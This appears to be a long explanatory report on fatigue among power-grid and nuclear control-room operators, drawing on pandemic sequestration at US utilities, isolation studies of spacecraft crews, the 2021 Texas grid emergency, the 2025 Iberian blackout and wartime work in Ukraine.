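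But low demand also raises voltage. A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power, which supports voltage. Production is proportional to the square of the voltage, and absorption to the square of the current. If the current falls by 10%, absorption falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its former level, while production hardly changes. The surplus reactive power raises the voltage.

Operators have to remove this surplus by disconnecting capacitors, connecting reactors or asking power plants to absorb more. Excess voltage can bring down a grid, as it did in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Voltage is often hardest to hold down during the circadian low, because demand is usually lowest in the small hours.

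The lighter workload may have both helped tired night crews and made them sleepier. Jensen's nuclear operators felt sleepiest on quiet nights, and a grid with little maintenance has many quiet hours. Demand patterns also changed. PJM's morning peak, which usually came between 7 and 8 a.m., arrived one or two hours later, and the company had to revise its forecasting method. Such changes are difficult for operators who rely on recognising familiar situations, especially if they are short of sleep.

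### What the volunteers gained and gave up

Sequestration offered protection from infection to people the company could not replace. PJM's *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus* (2021) describes what might happen without it. If an operator tested positive and the company had too few others to replace the whole shift, that operator's colleagues might have to keep working in a "dirty" control room while they waited for their own test results.

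Living on site also left more time for sleep. An operator who works 12 hours and travels an hour each way has 10 hours left for everything else, while one who walks back to a trailer has nearly 12. Volunteers also did not have to cook every meal or look after children. New York may have further helped its night workers sleep by housing them all at one site, where day workers relaxing outdoors would not wake them. The night workers also did not have to switch back to daytime hours for their families on days off, which gave their body clocks a better chance to adapt.

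But living at work also meant longer shifts at companies that had worked eight-hour ones, a change that Rosa's results suggest is hardest on the night crew. The volunteers also had to sleep in temporary housing, spend their free time with coworkers and worry about families they could not help. Heinbach said the hard part was leaving home for an unknown length of time. The volunteers had chosen to do this, unlike the staff whom Russian forces prevented from leaving the Chornobyl nuclear site in 2022.

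Longer shifts helped communication by cutting handovers from three a day to two, but the remaining handovers became harder. EPRI's *Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Overview*, a September 2020 brief about power plants, explains that people who meet in person can use gestures, eye contact and tone of voice to judge how confident a colleague is. Plants that stopped meeting in person got the best results from video calls and a written checklist, and EPRI ranked calls without video as the worst option. This matters most after a long night, when an operator may give a confident but muddled handover.

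### Advice on rest and rotation

The most detailed guidance for control rooms came from the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which US utilities work with the federal government on emergencies. The council's *Assessing and Mitigating the Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2021) calls sequestration probably the most effective way to protect control-room staff, but also the most expensive. It advises companies to house no more than two people in a trailer, provide exercise equipment, and help operators' families with childcare and groceries. It also recommends isolating enough operators that one can leave for an emergency at home.

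The guide gives a minimum stay of 14 days, the time a replacement crew needed to quarantine. It gives six weeks as the practical maximum and attributes this limit to the cost of support and the risk of infection when crews change. The six-week maximum still appeared in the July 2021 edition, a year after New York's volunteers had stayed for about eight weeks and some of PJM's for up to 10.

The sequestration guidelines recommend 12-hour shifts instead of eight-hour ones, because fewer shift changes mean less contact. They set no minimum for sleep or days off. Elsewhere in its control-centre advice, ESCC suggests rotating operators in and out every seven or 14 days and briefly warns about the length of shifts over such periods. It does not say how many consecutive 12-hour shifts are too many.

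Fatigue also depends on when sequestration begins, though the guide discusses timing in terms of infection. Several companies planned to sequester their staff once the number available fell to 150% of the minimum. A control centre that could run with 40% of its people would wait until only 60% were fit for work. By then, the healthy operators might have spent weeks covering for sick colleagues and would start their isolation tired. NYISO avoided this problem by starting early, but its operators had to stay longer.

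One utility in EPRI's brief built recovery time into its power-plant schedule by dividing operators and maintenance staff into five teams. Two teams worked 12-hour shifts for 14 days while two others rested at home on standby, then they swapped. The utility kept the fifth team for emergencies. Anyone who worked all 14 shifts put in 168 hours and then had two weeks off, an average of 42 hours a week. Although that average looks normal, 14 long shifts in a row is three or four times the usual run at Rosa's plant. The crew recovered only after the last shift, so they might have been least fit for work in the final days.

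Advice on mental health was brief. PJM warns in its list of best practices that sequestration can be "very disruptive" for staff and their families. The list recommends entertainment and on-site medical care but does not mention fatigue. NERC published its lessons from the pandemic in October 2021. *NERC Lessons Learned* (Bielak, 2021), a summary for PJM's members, has one line on mental health, telling companies to consider employees' psychological and mental health needs.

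Other emergency workers received more specific advice. The federal guide *Healthcare Personnel and First Responders* advised them to talk openly about stress, identify its causes together and ask what help their workplace offered. For ambulance services, ACEP's *Strategies to Mitigate EMS Absenteeism* recommended regular breaks, limits on overtime, a quiet room and rotation from high-stress to lower-stress tasks. It also advised managers to watch for fatigue caused by shift timing. A control room could adopt most of this, for example by moving an operator from a busy desk to a quieter one mid-shift.

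### What the lack of reported failures shows

NYISO, PJM and BC Hydro describe in detail how they housed and fed their operators, but give no figures for how long the operators slept, how alert they were or how many errors they made. Jason Bucholtz, who managed Alberta's control room, was certain that the pandemic had affected people's mental health but told Sakr (2022), in *Pandemic Response Pt. 3*, that he did not know how to measure it. In the same episode, Hallborg said that BC Hydro's customers did not know of anything that went bad.

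The power stayed on, which is some evidence that sequestration did not severely impair operators. If it had left them barely able to work, someone would probably have noticed within weeks. But a moderate increase in errors could easily have gone unseen, because most errors do no harm unless the grid is already in trouble, and colleagues catch many of the rest.

Rough SPAR-H estimates put the chance of error in a difficult diagnosis during a storm at 4% for a rested operator and 17% for a tired one. If a crew faced two such diagnoses during eight weeks of sequestration, the probability of getting both right would be 0.96 × 0.96 = 92% for a rested crew and 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% for a tired one. Even if fatigue had quadrupled the risk, the most likely outcome would still have been eight weeks without a serious mistake. The same reasoning would apply to any rare event.

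The good outcome does not show that sequestration was necessary, because the power also stayed on at utilities whose operators went home after every shift. Alberta's commuting crews stayed apart for about a year and a half, and the wave of control-room illness that Bucholtz recalled came later, in early 2022.

PJM could have compared its one isolated team with the operators in its two ordinary control rooms, since all of them worked on the same grid. A short reaction test at the start and end of each shift would have shown whether the isolated operators were less alert than their colleagues. Logs of late grid assessments and corrected switching instructions could have shown whether they made more errors. The isolated operators were volunteers, so the teams might have differed in other ways, but testing everyone before the isolation began would have partly corrected for this.

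### Running a life-support system in isolation

Researchers did collect such data from crews preparing for long space missions. For *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments* (1997), a doctoral thesis supervised by Bob Hockey at the University of Hull, Sauer tested three isolated groups on a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers kept the cabin's air within safe limits. When something failed, the participants had to notice, find the cause and take over by hand if necessary. At the same time, they had to acknowledge alarms and remember to record certain readings at set times.

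| Setting | Crew | Time isolated | Tests during isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure chamber, Canadian space simulation | 4 astronauts | 7 days | 6 sessions of 30 minutes |
| French base in Antarctica | 10 scientists and 6 technicians | 8 months | 8 sessions of 30 minutes |
| Simulator of the Mir space station, Moscow | 3 cosmonauts | 135 days | 57 sessions of an hour |

The work resembles a grid operator's in that automation does most of it, long quiet periods alternate with faults, and a person has to decide where to look.

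No group's performance broke down seriously, and the astronauts' improved. Their control failures fell from 4.0% before the week of isolation to 0.9% afterwards, and they responded to alarms twice as fast. Sauer attributes this mainly to practice, because they had received only two to four training sessions. A ground crew was supposed to take the same tests for comparison but was so busy that it completed only five of its 36 sessions, so Sauer could not tell whether the astronauts would have improved more outside the chamber.

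In Antarctica, performance stayed broadly stable for eight months, but technicians and scientists differed. Technicians misdiagnosed 28.4% of faults and scientists 4.4%, and the technicians fell further behind the scientists in controlling the system when more of the automatic controllers failed. The technicians' reported fatigue peaked in midwinter, when nobody could leave the camp, while the scientists' was declining. Sauer suggests that differences in ability may hardly show in normal operation but become critical in an emergency. A control room could therefore run smoothly through a quiet spring even if some of its operators would struggle in a storm.

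The most relevant result comes from the cosmonauts, who spent less time looking at the display of past trends as the months passed. They also checked the flow meters less often when everything was working, but kept checking them during faults. *Maintenance of complex performance during a 135-day spaceflight simulation* (Sauer, 1999) reports that they also tended to make more control actions. In the thesis, Sauer interprets this pattern as a shift from anticipating problems to reacting to them.

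Sauer doubts that the cosmonauts checked less because they knew the system well enough to need fewer readings. They got no better at keeping the air within limits, despite more than 50 hours of practice, and Sauer suspects that the strain of isolation cancelled out what they learned. The equivalent on a power grid would be an operator who deals competently with an overload but no longer looks for the next weak point beforehand. Counting blackouts wouldn't reveal this change, because it would cause no trouble on most days.

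The three cosmonauts also coped differently. After four weeks, one began to rate fatigue close to the maximum and anxiety close to zero, and took longer to identify faults in the second half of the mission. Another performed best on almost every task and reported no strain, but a separate experiment found signs of stress in this cosmonaut's breathing. Sauer suggests that this cosmonaut either did not feel the strain or did not want to admit it for fear of losing a place on future missions. Grid operators may have similar reasons to keep quiet about fatigue, and pleasant memories six years later are even weaker evidence than reports made at the time.

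Sauer also reviews an eight-week isolation study by the European Space Agency, which lasted about as long as New York's sequestration. Shortly before the end, the isolated crew became slower to respond to rare tones but not to frequent ones. For this test, the study had a comparison group outside isolation, which showed no such change. Both groups had the same exposure to the test, so the result is harder to explain by practice or boredom with it. However, a rare tone is a very simple stand-in for a rare alarm.

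### From a space simulator to a trailer

The New York volunteers had an easier confinement than the cosmonauts. They could play games outdoors and see their families through a gate, and their stay was less than half as long. They also worked on a real grid, where the consequences of a mistake would help keep them attentive. They had years of experience, whereas the cosmonauts began with five or six hours of training.

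In other respects, the simulations were less demanding. Each test lasted an hour at most, short enough for participants to sustain a special effort. An operator has to stay alert for 12 hours, possibly through the night and for several nights in a row, which Sauer's experiments did not examine. They also involved too few people to detect a small decline, especially in Moscow, where one of three cosmonauts behaved quite differently from the others.

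In another of Sauer's experiments, seventeen people who had learned the life-support task returned to it after eight months without practice. They performed about as well overall as before but took longer to diagnose faults, particularly if they had learned by memorising procedures rather than by studying how the system worked. The retirees and former operators whom PJM trained as reserves had far more experience, although some may have been away from the control room for longer than eight months.

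Sleep loss seems to be more harmful than isolation. During the 135-day mission, other researchers tested the cosmonauts on a simulated spacecraft navigation task. They found no general loss of skill, but performance suffered under extreme conditions that included 48 hours without sleep. Erin Flynn-Evans of NASA and colleagues later studied five four-person crews in a simulated spacecraft on missions planned to last 45 days. The Psychologist reports that these crews performed worse when they did not get enough sleep. Days off and a cool, dark place to sleep during the day are therefore at least as important as food and entertainment for operators housed in trailers.

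## The Texas power emergency of February 2021

In February 2021, a long freeze disabled so many Texas power plants that operators had to cut power for almost three days. In the first 40 minutes, they came close to losing the whole grid, and the emergency continued through several changes of shift. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, most of them for reasons connected with the outages, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and NERC.

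### A grid on its own

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) directs the grid that meets about 90% of the state's electricity demand. It owns no power plants or transmission lines and instructs the companies that do. ERCOT spokesperson Leslie Sopko told The Texas Tribune that nine operators are on duty at any time.

The Texas grid is not synchronized with neighbouring grids and connects to them only through direct-current lines of limited capacity, so when a Texas plant fails, the other Texas plants have to make up nearly all of the loss. The grid companies to the north and east also lost many plants that week and cut off some customers, but they could import nearly 13,000 megawatts from regions with milder weather. The frequency of their much larger grid stayed normal.

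ERCOT knew that severe cold was coming. *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event* (Magness, 2021), a presentation by its chief executive to the board, lists the preparations. ERCOT cancelled maintenance that affected more than 1,600 transmission devices, waived its pandemic restrictions to bring in more support staff, and prepared its buildings for people to stay on site. But the pandemic had reduced operators' practice. ERCOT had cancelled all its 2020 training sessions except one on restarting a dead grid, and it held no load-shedding drills that winter.

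### What happens at each frequency

When customers use more power than the plants produce, the extra energy comes from the rotation of the generators, which slow down. The grid's frequency falls as they slow, so a drop in frequency is the quickest sign of a shortage anywhere on the grid.

When generation falls short of demand, plants with spare capacity automatically raise their output within seconds. Automatic frequency control then signals selected plants to produce more. If that is not enough, operators start more plants or call on customers who have agreed to reduce their demand. ERCOT aims to keep at least 2,300 megawatts in reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of both a nuclear unit and the next largest unit.

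Once the reserves run out, only load shedding can restore the balance. Relays, devices that measure frequency on the spot, can disconnect circuits within about half a second. Operators can also order load shedding before frequency falls far enough to trigger the relays. ERCOT's operators telephone the transmission companies, each of which must cut a fixed share of the total and chooses which circuits to disconnect. If ERCOT ordered a cut of 1,000 megawatts, for example, Oncor would cut 360 and CenterPoint in Houston would cut 248.

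Generators need protection too, because running at low frequency can damage turbine blades. Their relays may disconnect them after a set time, which is shorter at lower frequencies. These were the main automatic settings in Texas that February:

| Frequency (hertz) | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 59.7 | Industrial customers under contract disconnect |
| 59.4 | Generators may disconnect after nine minutes |
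| 59.3 | Relays cut at least 5% of demand |
| 58.9 | Relays cut at least 15% in total |
| 58.5 | Relays cut at least 25% in total |
| 58.4 | Generators may disconnect after 30 seconds |
| 57.5 | Generators may disconnect at once |

Under these settings, if frequency stayed between 59.3 and 59.4 hertz, the generators' nine-minute timers would run, but no relay would cut demand to stop them. Operators would have to bring the frequency back up themselves.

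### From midnight to 2 a.m.

On the evening of Sunday 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts, and the plants met it. At 9:58 p.m. ERCOT cancelled its shortage warning. "We thought maybe we are OK for the rest of the night," Magness recalled in Bloomberg's *The Two Hours That Nearly Destroyed Texas's Electric Grid*.

Within minutes, plants began to fail much faster. Texas lost about 6,000 megawatts of generation in three hours, more than half of it because equipment froze. At 12:15 a.m. ERCOT declared the first of its three emergency levels and called on customers who were paid to reduce demand. At 1:07 it declared the second level, and four minutes later it told industrial customers to disconnect. This raised the grid's frequency for a while, but it also removed more than half of the demand that would have disconnected automatically if frequency had fallen to 59.7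 hertz.

At 1:18 a plant producing only 133 megawatts failed. It had supplied about 0.2% of demand, yet its loss lowered frequency by 0.031 hertz, because hardly any of the remaining plants had capacity to spare. Two minutes later, the operators declared the highest emergency level and ordered the first load shedding. FERC and NERC give the sequence of orders:

| Time | Frequency (hertz) | Cut ordered (megawatts) | Total ordered |
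|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 | 3,500 | 8,500 |
| 2:00 a.m. | 59.689 (at 1:57) | 2,000 | 10,500 |

The first order seemed to work, and by 1:26 frequency was back at 60 hertz. Then plants producing more than 1,500 megawatts failed or cut their output in about nine minutes, and another 1,712 megawatts was lost in the next five. At 1:51 frequency fell below 59.4 hertz and the generators' timers started.

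The grid's frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz, at 1:54. That was so close to the automatic trigger that some relays cut 276 megawatts anyway. The frequency climbed back above 59.4 hertz after four minutes and 23 seconds, with four minutes and 37 seconds left on the timers.

If the timers had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation could have disconnected. Customers were using about 61,600 megawatts at the time, so all three stages of automatic load shedding would have cut at least 25% of that, or 15,400 megawatts. At that minimum, the cut would have been too small to offset the lost generation even if no other plant had failed, and plants were still failing. FERC and NERC conclude that all of ERCOT's grid might have lost power. Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) reports that Magness told the board restoring the grid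 would have been extraordinarily difficult.

### Deciding before the last order takes effect

The operators also had to decide how much to cut before they could see the effect of their earlier orders. By 1:55 they had ordered cuts of 5,000 megawatts, but demand had fallen only 2,673 megawatts since 1:20, from 64,256 to 61,583. Much of the ordered reduction had probably not yet taken effect, because each order had to pass through a telephone call and a second company's control room. This comparison is rough, since demand also changes for other reasons. By 2:15 demand was 10,745 megawatts below its 1:20 level, slightly more than the total ordered.

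At 1:55, operators therefore could not tell from frequency alone whether the last order was too small or had not yet taken full effect. Waiting to find out would have used up time on the generators' timers. The operators instead ordered the largest cut of the night, and frequency overshot slightly, reaching 60.094 hertz at 2:09. By 2:30 they had told companies to reconnect 1,500 megawatts.

FERC and NERC judged that ERCOT's operators had carried out the emergency measures correctly. Some generating companies and market analysts wondered afterwards whether ERCOT had made the problem worse by cutting demand too fast. Bloomberg reports that the Sandy Creek coal plant near Waco disconnected at 1:56, around the time frequency dipped. But the dip began while plants were failing faster than demand was falling, so smaller or slower cuts would probably have prolonged it.

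If frequency had fallen another few thousandths of a hertz, relays would have cut about 5% of demand, or 3,100 megawatts, within a second. The Lower Colorado River Authority, a Texas utility, argued that this would have lifted frequency back above 59.4 hertz and stopped the timers. FERC and NERC were more worried that a sudden cut on top of the manual ones might have pushed voltage or frequency too high and disconnected more plants. They wrote that only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would have spread.

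### Closing the gap with automation

In May 2021 the Lower Colorado River Authority proposed relays for this situation. Under the rule in ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2022), relays cut at least 1.5% of demand if frequency stays at or below 59.5 hertz for 90 seconds. The minimum rises to 3% after 120 seconds and 4.5% after 150 seconds.

On the night of the emergency, frequency dropped below 59.5 hertz at about 1:50 and stayed well below it until 1:55. All three steps would have acted by about 1:54, around when frequency reached its lowest point. Without a telephone call, they would have cut about 2,800 megawatts (0.045 × 61,500), nearly as much as the operators ordered at 1:50.

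The relays cannot detect the generators' condition, however. Oncor warned that the scheme as first proposed could have further destabilised plants that were already struggling in February 2021, and a group of transmission companies then adjusted the scheme's settings. Texas's utility commission approved the rule in January 2023, according to ERCOT's *NOGRR226* (2021), the proposal's official record. Adoption was voluntary at first, and ERCOT set October 2024 as the earliest date for making the relays compulsory.

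ERCOT also made the ordinary automatic cuts more gradual. In March 2024, it replaced one step of 5% and two of 10% with five steps of 5% each, according to its *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024). Smaller steps should reduce the risk of cutting too much at once.

Operators can still order load shedding themselves. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) also requires them to order further manual cuts after the relays have acted if the grid has separated from its neighbours. The new relays therefore do a few minutes of the most urgent work, and operators decide what to do next.

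### Three days of load shedding

Frequency was back to normal soon after 2 a.m. on Monday, but the shortage of power kept growing. By that evening ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 megawatts, about a quarter of what peak demand would otherwise have been. Just before midnight on Wednesday, it ordered the last of this demand reconnected. Magness puts the duration of the cuts at 70.5 hours, compared with 7.5 hours during a similar freeze in 2011, when the cuts peaked at 4,000 megawatts. ERCOT returned to normal operations on Friday morning.

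Later crews faced some of the same danger as the first crew. Reserves fell below 1,430 megawatts, the minimum under NERC's rules, for about 4.5 hours on Monday, 1.9 hours on Tuesday and 0.7 hours on Wednesday. During those hours, the sudden loss of a large plant could have made the grid's frequency fall again.

From Monday to Friday, the control room exchanged more than 16,500 calls with power plants and transmission companies, compared with about 5,000 in a normal week. Spread evenly over nine operators, that would be one call per operator every four minutes, day and night, instead of the usual one every 18 minutes. The calls were surely spread less evenly, and support staff may have taken some. But even a short call interrupts whatever the operator is doing, and an instruction to cut or restore power needs a careful read-back.

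Some ERCOT staff lived at work during the crisis. Dan Woodfin, the director of system operations, slept in an office there throughout, Bloomberg reports. The control centre lost water, as many Texas homes did, and brought in portable toilets. Woodfin was a manager, and neither Bloomberg nor Magness says how many operators stayed on site, how long their shifts were or how much they slept.

### Why the outages did not rotate

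ERCOT had intended companies to rotate the outages, which usually means that each neighbourhood loses power for less than 45 minutes at a time, but many people went without power for days. ERCOT decides how much demand to cut, but local companies decide which circuits to disconnect, and they ran out of circuits to choose from.

Companies had to avoid disconnecting circuits that supplied hospitals, police stations and other critical customers. They also had to reserve circuits carrying at least 25% of demand for the automatic relays, since a relay cannot cut a circuit that is already off. Suppose a company has 100 equal circuits. It reserves 25 for the relays, and another 40 supply critical customers, a number chosen only for illustration. The company can rotate outages among the remaining 35. If it had to cut 10 circuits at a time, each of the 35 would be off for 45 minutes in about every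 two hours and 40 minutes. If it had to cut 28, each would be off 80% of the time, and if it had to cut 35, all of them would stay off with no rotation.

Some companies disconnected circuits that they had reserved for the relays that automatically cut load when frequency falls. This gave them more circuits to work with but weakened the protection against another fall in frequency. FERC and NERC note that the companies had designed their rotation plans for much smaller cuts.

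The cuts also worsened the shortage by disconnecting some facilities that produced and processed natural gas for power plants. ERCOT had not anticipated this effect, and most of the gas facilities the inquiry surveyed were missing from the companies' lists of critical customers. The companies had drawn up those lists long before the storm, so even an alert operator following them that night could have cut power to a gas facility without knowing it.

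Several later reforms addressed these problems. Texas passed a law that provides for at least one load-shedding drill each summer and each winter. Austin's city utility, Austin Energy (2022), said it was adjusting its circuits to have more choice when cutting power. NERC recommended more flexibility in how companies manage load shedding, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Report Suggests Greater UFLS Flexibility* (2022).

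### No finding on fatigue

The largest orders came between 1:50 and 2 a.m., near the start of the circadian low, but the hour alone is not evidence that ERCOT's operators were tired or that tiredness affected their decisions.

In their analysis of emergency operations, FERC and NERC credit ERCOT and its neighbours with "effective situational awareness" and prompt responses. That analysis covers power transfers and load shedding but not operators' hours or sleep, and it links no error to fatigue. FERC staff later praised the operators for preventing a worse catastrophe, according to RTO Insider's *Praise for ERCOT Operators' Performance in February 2021* (2022). At the board meeting, Austin Energy's general manager, Jacqueline Sargent, criticised ERCOT's communication rather than the night crew's performance, saying it had not made clear enough how severe the storm might be.

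ERCOT's operators first ordered cuts of 1,000 megawatts, then tripled the size of the cuts within minutes when these proved too small. Sleep-deprived people in laboratory experiments often failed to make that kind of change. The operators may have been well rested, the emergency may have kept them alert, or they may have helped one another.

Crews' performance on the first night also does not establish how they were doing by Wednesday, after days of constant calls. FERC and NERC were investigating why the power failed, and frozen plants and gas shortages were enough to explain that. A misheard instruction that a colleague corrected, or a restoration order issued ten minutes late, would have made little difference to their conclusions.

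### Spain and Portugal, with seconds to act

ERCOT's operators declared the first emergency level 99 minutes before the grid's frequency reached its lowest point. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the final collapse took less than half a minute.

ENTSO-E lists three large losses of generation in Spain: 355 megawatts at 12:32:57, 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts a second later. Spain lost 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds, more than Texas lost in the worst five minutes of the night of its emergency. High voltage was disconnecting the generators, many of which had been helping to lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. Each loss therefore raised the voltage further, which disconnected more generators.

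Spain had little voltage margin to begin with because it allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. The voltage was 435.4 kilovolts at the start of the second large loss, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, although investigators cautioned that the loss itself might have affected this reading.

Automatic load shedding, the last defence in Texas, was the wrong remedy here because cutting demand reduces the current in the lines, which raises voltage. Operators had no time to connect some reactors by hand, including ones that had been in use until minutes earlier. Power Magazine explains that voltage had been swinging up and down that morning, and operators had disconnected reactors when it was low.

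Operators had more time earlier in the day, since voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30, about two hours before the collapse. But according to pv magazine, they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power that generators were supposed to absorb and what they actually absorbed. Even an alert operator could therefore have missed the danger. The blackout also came at midday, far from the circadian low, and ENTSO-E attributes it to equipment, settings and rules. ENTSO-E recommends, among other things, modernising the automatic defences to respond to fast changes in voltage.

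## Ukrainian control rooms under occupation and attack since 2022

Ukrainian operators have had to cut power for weeks at a time, compared with three days in Texas, and the country has now entered its fifth winter since Russia began mass strikes on the grid. The most direct evidence about fatigue comes from the first month of the invasion, at the Chernobyl nuclear site, which no longer produced power.

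### A 12-hour shift that lasted 25 days

All of Chornobyl's reactors have shut down permanently, but staff still look after spent fuel and radioactive waste there around the clock. A night shift began work at 8 p.m. on 23 February 2022, expecting to leave 12 hours later. Russian forces seized the site the next day, and the train that normally brought the relief shift did not leave Slavutych, the town where many of the staff live.

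The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published regular updates based on reports from Ukraine's nuclear regulator. On 8 March 2022, it reported that the same shift of about 210 technical staff and guards had in effect lived at the Chernobyl site for 13 days (IAEA, *Update 15*, 2022). About half of the technical staff went home on 20 March, and the rest followed the next day, except for 13 who declined to leave (IAEA, *Update 28*, 2022). The historian Serhii Plokhy, drawing on the workers' own words, puts the shift at 25 days, or 600 hours (Plokhy, in *When a 12-Hour Shift Turned Into Three Weeks at Chernobyl*).

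Oleksandr Cherepanov, who processed liquid radioactive waste, described how people slept about a year later in hromadske's *"Drunk Russians and sleep on the tables". Surviving occupation*. They slept for three or four hours on tables, on boards laid across chairs or in the room where they changed clothes. Someone who needs 7.5 hours of sleep a night and gets 3.5 would lose 100 hours over 25 nights. Cherepanov stayed on after the shift change and got home on 9 April, 45 days after starting work.

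The foreman, Valentyn Heiko, persuaded the Russians to allow daily checks of everyone's blood pressure and psychological condition. Valerii Semenov, a senior engineer, recalled that the results got worse every day, though Plokhy gives no figures. One of the replacements was shocked by the exhaustion in colleagues' eyes, yet both incoming foremen thought Heiko looked energetic and ready to work. He may have been more tired than he looked, as one of Sauer's cosmonauts was, but he handed over carefully, briefing the new foremen in person and leaving them a memo on the Russian units at the site.

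The relief crew's 46 volunteers took over work normally done by 100 people, and some of the exhausted crew stayed, partly to help them. The plant sent two foremen this time because Heiko's experience had shown that a shift lasting weeks was too much for one. The IAEA reported that the volunteers then waited three weeks for their own relief.

### Maintenance stops

On 13 March 2022, Ukraine's regulator reported that Chornobyl's staff had stopped repairing and maintaining safety-related equipment, partly because of "physical and psychological fatigue" after nearly three weeks of non-stop work (IAEA, *Update 20*, 2022).

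At Chornobyl, an official body named a task that the crew had stopped doing and gave fatigue as a reason. It did so while the crew was still on duty, before anyone knew how the occupation would end. The accounts from New York in 2020 and Texas in 2021 contain no evidence as direct as this.

But by then the regulator had lost direct contact with the crew and relied on plant managers outside the site. It was also pressing for the crew's relief, which gave it a reason to emphasise their exhaustion. In April, according to the IAEA's *Update 47* (2022), Ukraine said that maintenance and repairs had halted when Russia took control in late February, and that the site still lacked people to do them. On that account, the work stopped before the crew was exhausted. The crew may have kept up a few essential repairs at first and stopped those later, but the IAEA does not say so.

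If fatigue contributed, the crew responded to it by dropping work that could wait, much as Sauer's cosmonauts did. This can be a sensible way to save energy for urgent tasks, but the neglected work eventually matters. In April, radiation sensors at Chornobyl were still out of service because nobody was there to repair them, and Ukraine warned that other safety equipment might also fail.

### What a closed plant can postpone

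Chornobyl's crew could postpone much of its work. It suspended all handling of nuclear material, and Cherepanov's workshop stopped processing waste once the stores were full. Losing all outside electricity on 9 March did not create an immediate danger. Diesel generators powered the important systems, and the spent-fuel pool held enough water to carry away the heat without electricity, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022). The outside supply was stable again from 14 March.

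A grid company can also postpone maintenance, but it has to keep supply and demand balanced, and operators in Texas had only minutes to act. People who can safely watch over a fuel pool on four hours' sleep might still be too slow to balance a grid, so the lack of an accident at Chornobyl is little reassurance about a tired crew on a working grid.

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on 4 March, but its staff kept working in three shifts a day and could go home in between. The regulator still described their morale as very low. Comparing the two plants might have helped to separate the effects of fear from those of missing relief, although their work was very different. The IAEA listed the effects of stressful working conditions among the subjects needing further assessment, but it published no measurements of either crew's performance.

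### Staying at the panel during attacks

Most reporting on Ukraine's grid is about repair crews, whose work is dangerous and easy to photograph. In *Reporter's notebook*, Culverwell (2026) describes visiting a damaged power plant in November 2026, where workers who had been hammering and welding left for the bunkers with "the same exhausted expression" when the siren sounded. Their exhaustion is not evidence about control-room staff, many of whom do not go to the bunkers at all.

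Journalists mostly interview control-room staff who run a single power plant. Much less is public about the system operators, who direct the whole grid for the state company Ukrenergo. But both jobs require watching a panel, responding to alarms and acting correctly within minutes.

During the first winter of attacks, Kyiv Post visited a plant with about 1,000 workers that belonged to DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company. Sirens sounded up to five times a day. Most workers went to the shelters, while three or four with helmets and bulletproof vests stayed to run the central control panel. One missile landed 50 metres from the control room.

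Two years later, operators at another DTEK plant worked behind sandbags and kept the system running by hand during attacks (Reuters, *Meet the energy workers battling to keep the lights on in Ukraine*, 2024). By January 2026, Oleksandr Adamov, who works at a plant that heats part of a city, was watching the panel from a steel capsule too low to stand up in. At least two people have to stay there during an attack. Adamov told CNN that even when a strike stops the equipment, someone must make sure it stops correctly, and operators leave the capsule if they need to intervene by hand (Vlasova, *‘We have to keep people warm’*).

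Ukrenergo's chief executive, Vitaliy Zaichenko, said in late 2025 that the company was building underground bunkers for control rooms and for the relays that protect equipment, according to Kyiv Post. Russian drones had begun to dive onto their targets from above, where walls of sandbags or stones give no protection.

Adamov described a rush of adrenaline during attacks and said that the real fear came afterwards. The rush may keep a tired operator awake through a strike, but it may have faded by the time operators have to work out what the grid has lost. Operators may also return from a night off no more rested than before if they spent it listening to explosions in a cold flat. Some of the largest attacks came overnight, and in late 2025 Kyiv and other cities had daily power cuts of 12 hours or more.

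### Long shifts and few replacements

Operators at the plant that Kyiv Post visited worked 12-hour shifts. One of them, Volodymyr, said the workload had grown because many people refused to work there, leaving mainly the old and the young. A specialist in the electrical department, outside the control room, reported working seven days a week. The control-room operators did not say how many days off they had.

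Of the accounts from people in the grid's own control rooms, Olena Vaskovska's describes the longest shifts. She ran equipment at a Ukrenergo substation near the front, and recalls in UNDP's *Bringing light to people against all odds* that staff there switched to 24 hours on duty and 24 hours off after the invasion. That schedule averages 84 hours a week, but staff worked only when their manager called them in, so the real figure may have been lower. Vaskovska carried two days' food to work in case nobody came to take over.

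In May 2022, Vaskovska moved to a larger substation that was short of staff. Despite about 20 years in the industry, Vaskovska first had to pass an exam on the new site's layout. The exam was taken remotely, during one of the heaviest bombardments of nearby Bakhmut. Even experienced operators must learn a new site before they can fill in for colleagues there, because much of what they know is specific to the site where they work.

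Russian attacks on DTEK's thermal plants had killed five employees and injured 62 by December 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'It's a second front line'* (2025). Ukrainian officials say at least 160 energy workers have been killed and more than 300 wounded across the sector, according to an Associated Press report carried by UNB. These counts do not separate control-room staff from repair crews, who probably account for many of the deaths because they work in the open. In the Museum of Civilian Voices' *As a power engineer, I feel needed here*, DTEK employee Tetiana describes a shortage of specialists, some of whom had moved to safer regions while others had joined the army.

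Mykhailo, a turbine operator, told the Associated Press that quitting could mean losing the profession or being sent to the front, whereas the volunteers in New York's trailers could expect to return to ordinary life. Operators may therefore keep showing up for work even when they are not coping well.

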